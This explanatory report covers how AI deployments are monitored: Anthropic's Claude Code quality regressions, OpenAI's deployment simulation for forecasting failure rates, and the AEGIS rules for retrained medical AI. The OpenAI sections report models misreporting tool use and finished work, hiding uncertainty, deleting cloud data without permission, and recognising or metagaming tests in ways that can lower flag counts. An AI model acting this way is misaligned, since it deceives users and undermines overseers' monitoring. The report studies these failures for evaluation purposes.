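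On the other hand, the drop appeared in two models, so chance is a less likely explanation. Restoring a prompt also takes little effort, so Anthropic was right to act without strong evidence. But the 3% figure doesn't measure how much worse Claude Code had become for its users.

Anthropic said the length limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Whether testing lines one at a time reveals such a combination depends on the starting prompt. Suppose a prompt scores 80 without lines A and B, 80 with either alone, and 77 with both. Adding each line separately to the basic prompt reveals no harm, but removing either line from the full prompt (ablation) raises the score to 80 and reveals the problem. If the score is instead 77 with A, B or both, removing only one line changes nothing, so ablation misses the harm each line causes.

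Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, avoided this problem by testing every combination. They gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems with three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, or 27 prompts in all. For each combination of all three kinds of instruction, they calculated an interaction:

interaction = actual score − (basic score + effect of format + effect of persona + effect of urgency)

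The most negative value, −12.2 points, came from GPT-4o mini when the prompt asked for JSON, a structured format, described the model as an expert and stressed the importance of the task. As the most extreme of 40 results, it probably overstates the typical effect. The GPT-4.1 models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions better, were less prone to the effect. Combinations can therefore matter, but the size of the problem in current Claude models is unknown. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical because a prompt with ten optional lines has 1,024 versions, while removing one line at a time requires only 11 tests.

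### Matching a decline to a change

The same procedure would have helped in both episodes:

1. Log every change, with its start and end times and the requests it can affect.
2. Record the model, platform, server type, software version and settings with every request, complaint and test score.
3. For each change, compare the requests it could affect with those it could not, before and after it took effect.
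4. Run tests through the live service, using the same program and default settings as customers.
5. Undo the suspected change and check that the scores recover.

The log has to include changes that seem harmless, such as a new default setting or the removal of an old workaround. It also has to be exact. Anthropic's 2025 account dates the deployment behind the compiler error to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another, and the corrupted output also began on 25 August. Step 4 helps confirm that the log matches what is running. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who reported that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal.

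Invented figures for the bug that deleted reasoning show how step 3 works. The table gives complaints per 1,000 sessions:

| Sessions | Before 26 March | After 26 March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed after more than an hour | 2.0 | 5.0 | +3.0 |
| All others | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 |

The rise of 0.4 in the other sessions can't be due to the bug. Subtracting that rise leaves 2.6 complaints per 1,000 sessions that the bug could explain. Perhaps complaints rose in the other sessions because people had read complaints online and complained more readily. The calculation assumes that without the bug, complaints would have risen by the same amount in both groups. If Anthropic had released another change on 26 March that affected only long sessions, and resumed sessions tended to be long, the analyst might blame the bug for complaints that the other change caused.

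A staged release makes the comparison more reliable. The company gives a change to a random group first, as in an A/B test, then gradually to more users, and avoids starting two changes in the same group at once. Each stage has to be large enough and long enough to reveal a fault. If 5% of sessions are resumed ones, and a bug cuts their success rate from 90% to 70%, the overall rate falls by 1 point, and detecting that takes about 14,700 sessions in each group. If the company analyses resumed sessions separately, it needs only about 1,200 sessions in each group, about 60 of them resumed. Duration matters too, because a bug that appears only after an hour's inactivity can't show up in a 30-minute trial.

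### Whether the 2025 remedies could have caught the 2026 faults

In September 2025, Anthropic promised three improvements:

- evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of the system;
- continuous quality evaluations on the true production systems;
- better tools for investigating users' feedback without sacrificing their privacy.

It had also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, which addressed only the corrupted output.

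How much the second promise could have helped in 2026 depends on what counts as the production system. The API was working normally, so tests that queried it directly would have missed all three changes. Tests that ran the public version of Claude Code with its default settings would have included the lower effort and the length limits. They could have detected the deleted reasoning only by leaving a session idle for more than an hour and then continuing it. Almost nobody would design such a test without already suspecting the fault.

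More sensitive evaluations were directly relevant to the length limits, since a broader set revealed the drop, but Anthropic made the mistake of running that set only after the release. For the lower effort, the evaluations were already accurate. Better tools for handling feedback could have helped with all three changes, but Anthropic hasn't said whether they were in use by March. Its 2026 account doesn't discuss the earlier promises. It reports that engineers could immediately rule out the API and the servers that run the models, which may be a benefit of the work done after 2025.

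Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, found a similar pattern in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. Wu judged that the automated checks in place before 15 incidents could not have fully caught any of the faults, and that the checks added afterwards would at least partly block faults of the same kind in 13 cases. This is an owner's assessment of one small system, but it fits Anthropic's experience, in which the 2025 remedies were aimed at the servers and the next faults arose in the program that customers use.

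Anthropic's promises of April 2026 are closer to that program. More staff will use the exact public version, and Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, along with further ablations. Anthropic also improved its automated code reviewer after finding that Opus 4.7 could detect the deletion bug when given enough of the surrounding code, while Opus 4.6 could not. That test covered only one known bug and did not count false alarms.

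Anthropic promised gradual releases, more evaluations and "soak periods" for any change that "could trade off against intelligence". During a soak period, a change runs for a while before it goes further. This rule depends on someone recognising such a change. The engineers who cleared old reasoning thought they were saving processing costs, and those who adjusted the load balancing in 2025 thought the change was routine. A safer rule would require at least a short staged release for every change that can affect what the model receives or where a request goes.

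### Are such cases typical?

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, August 2026) classifies 19 of 36 public incidents involving AI systems (53%) as "silent", meaning that no alert went off and people discovered the problem through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Bajaj interprets these incidents as missed by both monitoring and evaluation. The data don't support that interpretation, because the classification doesn't establish that anyone had run an evaluation that could have caught the problem.

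The choice of incidents also affects the figure. Bajaj selected cases with documented harm from court documents, regulators' files, academic papers, company postmortems and the press. A fault that monitoring catches within minutes seldom ends up in court, so this method probably inflates the silent share. *FailureAtlas* also points out that a silent fault nobody ever notices doesn't enter any record, which lowers the silent share, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

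Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of evaluation itself, a category that Bajaj defines as silent. Without that category, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent. A second expert labelled 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure in all of them, but this agreement did not cover whether the failures were silent. The reference list gives the catalogue number of Wu's paper with a different title and different authors, which suggests that Bajaj did not check the sources carefully.

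Many of the incidents also have little in common with Anthropic's. In one, a lawyer submitted court citations invented by ChatGPT. Another involved the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999. Neither was a case of a working AI system getting worse. Bajaj found no silent incidents among four infrastructure failures and concluded that ordinary error monitoring detects such failures promptly, but Anthropic's three faults of 2025 are clear counterexamples.

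A company's internal records are a better source, because they include incidents that never reached the public. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The monitors for generative AI also raised more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%), and engineers took about 70% longer on average to bring generative AI incidents under control.

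These figures cover every kind of incident, including outages. In a closer study of severe incidents in generative AI services, the main symptom was low-quality answers in 10.7% of cases and slow or failing services in about half. Faults like Anthropic's were therefore a minority of the severe incidents that Microsoft recorded, although people who notice a slightly worse answer may not report it. Chen, Yan and colleagues observed that users often discovered invalid outputs, but did not publish the share. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview at the time, which may partly explain the monitors' poor performance.

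## OpenAI's deployment simulation: forecasting failure rates and checking them after release

OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of GPT-4o, and Anthropic's missed the faults in Claude Code, partly because the test questions differed from how people used the models. OpenAI now also tests a new model on conversations that people had with the previous one. This method, called deployment simulation, forecasts how often the new model will fail in particular ways, such as inventing facts or producing hateful text. After release, OpenAI can measure how often the same failures occur in live use and compare the results with the forecast.

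### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Sample past conversations. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent use of the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Let the new model write the next reply, in an environment that imitates the live service.
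3. Search the replies for new kinds of failure with an automated audit.
4. Add any new failures to the list, freeze the instructions for the graders and count the failures. The share of simulated replies with a given failure is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on live conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Only the last reply comes from the new model. If the sampled message is the user's third, the old model wrote the two earlier replies, and the simulation ends before the user can react to the new model's reply. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

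OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The GPT-5 conversations were the starting data, so the forecasts cover only the other three releases. The GPT-5.4 forecast covers 20 categories of failure, 11 involving disallowed or harmful content and nine involving misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

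The sample leaves out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes OpenAI's staff, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use of the API or the coding tool Codex. The forecasts could be badly wrong for a law firm that uploads contracts, for example, and nobody could tell from this study.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The second set is therefore a blind forecast but not a forecast made before release. (The paper describes the first set as earlier than the release, although its measurement dates imply a release on 5 March. A difference in time zones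 might explain this.)

### Measuring the size of an error

Most of the failures are rare, so the researchers count them per 100,000 replies and express errors as ratios. For a forecast rate r₁ and an observed rate r₂:

error factor = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

A perfect forecast has a factor of 1. If the observed rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have a factor of 2.

The ratio is undefined when one of the rates is zero, so the researchers replace the raw rate K/N, for K failures in N replies, with (K + 1/2)/(N + 1). With no failures in 100,000 replies, the smoothed rate is about 0.5 per 100,000. With 200 failures, it is about 200.5 per 100,000, so the adjustment matters only for very rare failures.

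The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's live rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall when the rate more than tripled.

Other forecasts were much better. The table compares six of them with the simplest alternative, assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

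| Failure | GPT-5.2 live | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 live | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
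| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error factor over all the forecasts was 1.5.

### Comparison with difficult prompts

OpenAI's usual safety tests include Challenging Prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but the failure rates they produce are very different from live rates. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer to 5.7% of the Challenging Prompts about hate, compared with 0.039% of live replies.

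Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation and the difficult prompts could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They compared nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. The live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

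Part of this advantage comes from one category, extremism. In all three releases, neither the old nor the new model gave any unsafe answers to the difficult prompts in that category, and the researchers counted these ties as wrong predictions. Without extremism, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the difficult prompts seven out of ten, a difference too small to establish much. Counting the ties as failures is defensible, though, because a test on which every model scores zero is useless for forecasting.

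When the live rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the trend correctly in eight of 14 cases and the difficult prompts did so in nine, neither much better than chance. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was correct 74% of the time. The Decoder reported 92%, but that figure covers only the 13 larger changes.

Both methods predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the live rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

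For GPT-5.4, the researchers also forecast live rates from the difficult-prompt scores by fitting a line to the results of three earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were closer to the live rates than the line's in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The line is a weak baseline, since a fit to three points can be far off. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, its forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, while the live rate was 11.4. The researchers corrected an error in this comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmation.

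### Comparison with assuming no change

Across 60 forecasts, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In every model, some failures are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the observed rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

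The researchers had planned a formal comparison between the two. For each category, they scored a forecast p by how improbable it made the live result of K failures in N replies:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. The study took the differences between the two methods' scores in each of the 20 categories, then reversed their signs in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the actual average did (p = 0.66). The study therefore provides no evidence that the simulation was better overall than assuming no change.

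It isn't good evidence that the two are equal either, because common failures dominate the score. The same percentage error counts about 70 times as much for fabricated facts as for extremism. The simulation did worse than the old rates on fabricated facts, which almost exactly cancelled its advantage on false claims about tools, and calculator hacking then put it behind overall. The result is also fragile. The registered analysis miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting this moved the p-value for the comparison with the old rates from 0.20 to 0.66.

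The result matters for monitoring because a company that measures live failure rates already has the old rate without running a simulation. The old rate is also the safer baseline. If analysts compared live results with the simulated rate, errors in the simulation would look like changes in the model. They would see fabricated facts rise from a simulated 127.2 to a live 322.3 and suspect a serious fault, although the live rate had risen by only 20% since GPT-5.2.

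But a forecast that assumes the old rate will continue cannot predict a change. The simulation was closer to the live rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. Before release, nobody knows which categories will change that much.

A possible compromise is to multiply the old model's live rate by the relative change in the simulation. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that change to GPT-5.2's live rate gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or 54.4. This is much closer to the observed 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5, because the simulation was too low for both models. For non-violent wrongdoing, however, scaling turns a good forecast of 12.0 into 8.0, when the live rate was 11.4. Over the nine categories that allow the calculation, the average error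 factor (a geometric mean) is about 1.4 for the scaled forecast, 1.5 for the raw one and 1.6 for the old model's live rate.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real service, or because people's conversations change after the release. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation after GPT-5.4 came out. GPT-5.4 again wrote new replies, but to conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4 itself. This gives three rates to compare:

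forecast / live = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / live)

Any difference between the forecast and the rerun comes from the conversations, because both use the same model and environment. The live measurement uses the same model and kind of conversation as the rerun, so a difference between those two comes from the environment.

Suppose the forecast is 10, the rerun gives 20 and the live rate is 40. The change in conversations and the environment each contribute a factor of 2, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 4. If the live rate were 10 instead, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would be exactly right. An accurate forecast for one release therefore doesn't guarantee that the simulation is realistic.

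For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error factor would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service. They have since fixed it. That is encouraging because the software, unlike what users ask, is under the company's control.

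The full calculation requires live conversations with the new model. Before those exist, a company can measure the environment's error by simulating the old model on that model's own conversations and comparing the result with its live rate.

OpenAI also tracked live failure rates from week to week. In the median category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. In the categories with the largest variation, it varied more between models. Users' requests change with the seasons and the news, and OpenAI altered system prompts and other settings while each model was in service, so the system was not constant even within a single release.

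Chance probably contributed too. If the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over its 14 weeks, each week would have about 14,000, and a failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average.

An analyst who compares the week after a release with the week before could easily mistake this ordinary variation for an effect of the new model. The researchers sampled old conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

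### What the graders measure

The graders were copies of GPT-5 Thinking, each with instructions for one kind of failure. Using the same graders before and after release prevents a change in grading from being mistaken for a change in the model, but the grades can still be wrong.

If a grader detects a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good replies, a true failure rate r produces this measured rate:

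measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose s is 80% and f is 0.01%, which is ten false alarms per 100,000 good replies. A true rate of 20 per 100,000 then gives a measured rate of about 26. If the true rate doubles to 40, the measured rate rises to about 42, an increase of only 62%. The forecast could predict both measurements perfectly and still understate the increase in the true rate. Many of the categories have live rates below 20 per 100,000, so false alarms could make up much of the total even if the grader wrongly flags only one good reply in 10,000.

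OpenAI has reported problems of this kind in two system cards. In the GPT-5.5 card, it traced one evaluation score to requests to translate text with disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations. In the GPT-5.6 card, it noted that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision.

A frozen grader can also become less sensitive when the model changes. For the misalignment categories, the graders assess both the model's written reasoning and its answer. For example, they count a fact as fabricated if the reasoning indicates that the model had grounds to think it false. If a later model writes down less of its reasoning, the measured rate will fall even if the model fabricates just as much. In September 2026, Tomek Korbak, one of the paper's main contributors, told Transformer that he was "deeply worried" because the reasoning of OpenAI's models was becoming harder to monitor.

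### Whether models recognise the simulation as a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model's overseers will judge it.

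| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covert pursuit of other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The traditional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The live conversations that the model misclassified as tests mostly came from people doing schoolwork or trying out the model's abilities.

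Both kinds of suspicious reasoning were rarer in the simulation than in live use. A participant in an online discussion of the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that this is because tools sometimes return errors or files change unexpectedly in live use, which makes models suspect a test. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool errors often lead to misaligned behaviour, so if the simulation contains fewer such surprises, it may also produce too few failures.

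The experiment used the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations in which a different model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the difference. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *EvalDetectBench*, using an earlier version of OpenAI's technique. They had six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. For real transcripts, which model had written the text accounted for about 11% of the variation in the judgments. All the judges found text by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use.

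Li and colleagues then replaced the last few messages of each conversation with text from the judging model. Even after nine messages were replaced, the original writer still accounted for between 8% and 11% of the variation. Changing only the final reply, as deployment simulation does, therefore leaves traces of the earlier model. The clearest differences were between different companies' models, so this is probably a smaller problem when OpenAI continues GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4 than when an outsider tests Claude on old ChatGPT conversations. They measured how models classify transcripts, not how often models fail, so we can't tell from their result how much these traces affect the accuracy of the forecasts.

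### Simulating tools for coding agents

Simulating a chat reply requires little more than the conversation so far, but a coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send data over a network. The files have changed by the time of the simulation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent.

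Williams and colleagues therefore had another model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, and they supplied the simulating model with four aids:

- the original conversation, including its tool errors;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could run commands;
- a database of earlier tool requests and responses;
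- access to network services without permission to change anything.

To test the simulation's realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of each task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the endings apart. The researchers had improved both the simulation and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, so a judge not used in this process might distinguish the endings more reliably.

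Realistic endings don't guarantee accurate failure rates, but the study also checked the rates more directly. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. OpenAI says the rates matched "just about, within error bars".

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT. The new models wrote replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower failure rate 64% of the time.

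Some errors were much larger than the average of 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, included two more models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. In the six categories most closely related to tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This isn't surprising, since two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

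Outsiders also can't read the models' full reasoning. Without it, the average error factor for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can often judge from the answer alone whether a model has claimed a personal experience, but it needs the reasoning to detect whether the model was less sure than it sounded.

Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat conversations, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios. For these models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the order,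 but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the concern remains.

### Failures too rare to appear

A simulation can only count failures that occur in it. The chance that a failure with rate r never appears in n replies is (1 − r)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−nr). If a failure happens once in 10 million replies, a simulation of a million replies has a 90% chance of missing it. The simulation would need about 30 million replies to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. A model that answers a billion requests a day would produce the same failure about 100 times a day. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at one failure in 200,000 messages and continues to use deliberately hostile testing for rarer failures.

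The limit is higher for failures that nobody has thought of, because the audit has to identify them first. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times. In a sample of 700,000 live conversations, a failure with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's live conversations, so the researchers concluded that none exceeded that rate.

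The weak point is the assumption about the audit. Its only support is a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, which showed that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was a relatively common failure, and the researchers describe this evidence as limited.

One way to detect rarer failures is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a failure with an overall rate of one in 10 million occurs only in conversations about weapons, which make up 1% of the total. Its rate in those conversations is one in 100,000, so a million of them would contain about ten cases, compared with 0.1 in an ordinary sample of the same size. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.01 gives the overall rate. The method fails if the dangerous conversations are about other topics.

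Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of replies needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a similar weighting to a model's possible answers to a single question. Pernice and Aranguri blended a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a less safe version of itself, and estimated the original model's rare harmful behaviour with one-thirtieth of the usual samples. Neither technique can supply requests that are missing from the old conversations, such as those people will make when a new model can control their computer and the old one could not.

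### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish simulated rates, but not yet another check as thorough as the one for GPT-5.4. It forecast rates for GPT-5.5 from conversations with GPT-5.4. By the GPT-5.6 system card in July 2026, it had changed its simulation so much that it judged a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's live rates infeasible, so the fifth step of the method was not completed for GPT-5.5. Saving the simulated replies would have let OpenAI regrade them with newer graders, but correcting for a changed environment would have required running the old and new simulations side by side for one release.

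For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with one of GPT-5.5. It predicted that the new model would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often and misreport finished work about 30% less often. Both changes are smaller than a factor of 1.5, and for changes that small, the earlier forecasts of disallowed content got the direction right in only eight of 14 cases. Both are also smaller than the simulation's median error, which was still a factor of 1.5 when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations. The forecasts can be right only if most of that error is common to both models. OpenAI also found no calculator hacking in the simulation, but this result deserves caution because of the 21-fold underestimate for GPT-5.4.

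The results from simulating coding agents were a clearer warning. They indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model, but gave no figures. Some of the simulated tasks came from staff use of an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the old model's tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, now also the judge of realism, mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42% of the time.

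In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk situations. Astra received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of coding work with Codex. The drop in flags could reflect a real improvement, but Transformer reported that Astra relies less on written reasoning than its predecessor and more often mentions that it is being tested. Both changes could lower the number of flags without making the model safer in use.

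## AEGIS: rules that turn measurements into decisions

A hospital that monitors an AI system may find that the system's test score has held steady, but the patients' data have changed and several doctors have complained. It then has to decide whether to keep using the system, ask experts to review it, update it or withdraw it. Writing the rules for this decision before seeing the results makes it harder for people who favour an update to find reasons to discount the bad ones.

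In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) set out rules for turning measurements into decisions about medical AI that its manufacturer retrains after release. They tried the rules on two public data sets, one for detecting sepsis and one for outlining brain tumours in scans.

### How the scheme works

At each assessment, the manufacturer adds the newest patient data to the training data and trains a new version of the model. It then checks whether the new version is fit for release and, separately, whether the version already in use is still safe.

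The first answer depends mainly on the *golden set*, a fixed collection of labelled cases that the manufacturer never uses for training. In the sepsis example, it consists of 4,067 of the 20,336 intensive-care patients from Hospital A. Every version makes predictions for these same patients.

The drift score is the share of 34 inputs that differ between the newest batch of patients and earlier ones. As described for chest X-rays, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a Bonferroni correction determines which inputs differ.

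The software then goes through four rules and stops at the first that fits:

1. Reject the new version if its sensitivity on the golden set is below 0.65.
2. Send it for clinical review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly leaves unflagged) is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
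3. Approve it conditionally, with closer monitoring, if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 or there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm covers the version in use. It goes off if that version's sensitivity on the newest batch is below 0.65 or more than 0.02 to 0.03 below the version's golden-set score, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. An approval and an alarm can therefore occur together.

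None of these outputs is an instruction to withdraw the system. When a rejection and an alarm coincide, the version in use is at risk and the manufacturer has no acceptable replacement. Afdideh and colleagues say this calls for escalation to regulators, but someone still has to judge whether patients would be better off without the model.

### The 11 sepsis assessments

The first six assessments used ordinary data from Hospital A. The researchers designed the other five to exercise all the possible decisions.

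| Assessment | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First model | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0 | Approve |
| 1–5 | More Hospital A patients | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from Hospital A, half from Hospital B | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 Hospital A patients | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0 | Clinical review |
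| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 Hospital A patients | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted labels and values | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

In assessment 6, sensitivity on the golden set was the highest so far, but the drift score showed that 14 of the 34 inputs had changed. Conditional approval was sensible because the golden set contains no patients from Hospital B, so a high score on it is not evidence about them.

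The disagreement was sharper in assessment 8, where all 34 inputs had changed. The version in use failed on the new records, while the new version still passed on the golden set. The researchers argue that when the version in use is failing, the new one should be released sooner. But none of the four rules uses the new version's accuracy on the newest batch. If real patients had changed this much, the new version might have failed on their records too.

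The approval also seems to break rule 2. A sensitivity of 0.697 is 0.026 below the first version's, and a smaller shortfall of 0.021 led to a review in assessment 7. The article mentions a "gold-standard deferral" that accompanies the alarm and apparently suspends this comparison, but its step-by-step rules don't include this exception. A manufacturer would have to write the exception down and justify it, because a fault in the old version doesn't show that the new one is good.

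The drift bands have a gap as well. If 11 to 23 of the 34 inputs change, the new version gets conditional approval, and if 31 or more change, the alarm goes off. If 24 to 30 change, neither happens, and a version that does well on the golden set gets full approval. Afdideh and colleagues left the gap deliberately, so that the output would not switch back and forth between conditional approval and alarm. But it means that a larger shift gets a milder response than a smaller one. Extending conditional approval to every drift score above 0.30 would solve this, because the alarm is a separate output.

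In assessments 6 to 9, sensitivity varied between 0.697 and 0.824 while the AUROC stayed between 0.919 and 0.922, so the four versions ranked patients about equally well. Sensitivity probably varied because the software set a new alert threshold each time, with a target sensitivity of 75%. The version in assessment 7 may have needed only a different threshold.

The version approved in assessment 9 wrongly flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 6.7% for the first version. Rule 2 compares later versions with the first only on sensitivity, so the false alarm rate more than doubled without triggering a review.

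### Where the thresholds came from

The floor of 0.65 is the combined sensitivity of standard early warning scores in published reviews, chosen on the principle that AI should not do worse than existing tools. But hospitals use those scores during treatment, while the example model used data from the whole intensive care stay. The length of the stay was one of the model's most influential inputs, and nobody knows that length until the patient leaves. A sensitivity above 0.65 on this easier task therefore doesn't show that the model matches existing tools.

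The researchers say they derived the drift bands from the normal variation in assessments 0 to 5, but the drift score was zero in all six, which gives no reason to choose 0.30 over, say, 0.10. The researchers describe all their thresholds as illustrative and expect manufacturers to derive their own from a formal risk analysis under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices.

A fixed drift band also requires a fixed batch size. Afdideh and colleagues compared Hospital A's patients with 100 batches of each size from Hospital B:

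| Patients per batch | Average drift score | Batches that reached 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.538 | 100% |

The real difference between the hospitals is the same in every row, but larger samples make it easier to detect, as with the X-rays. The score therefore measures both the size of the shift and the strength of the evidence for it. The researchers conclude that a threshold of 0.30 needs batches of about 500 patients or more.

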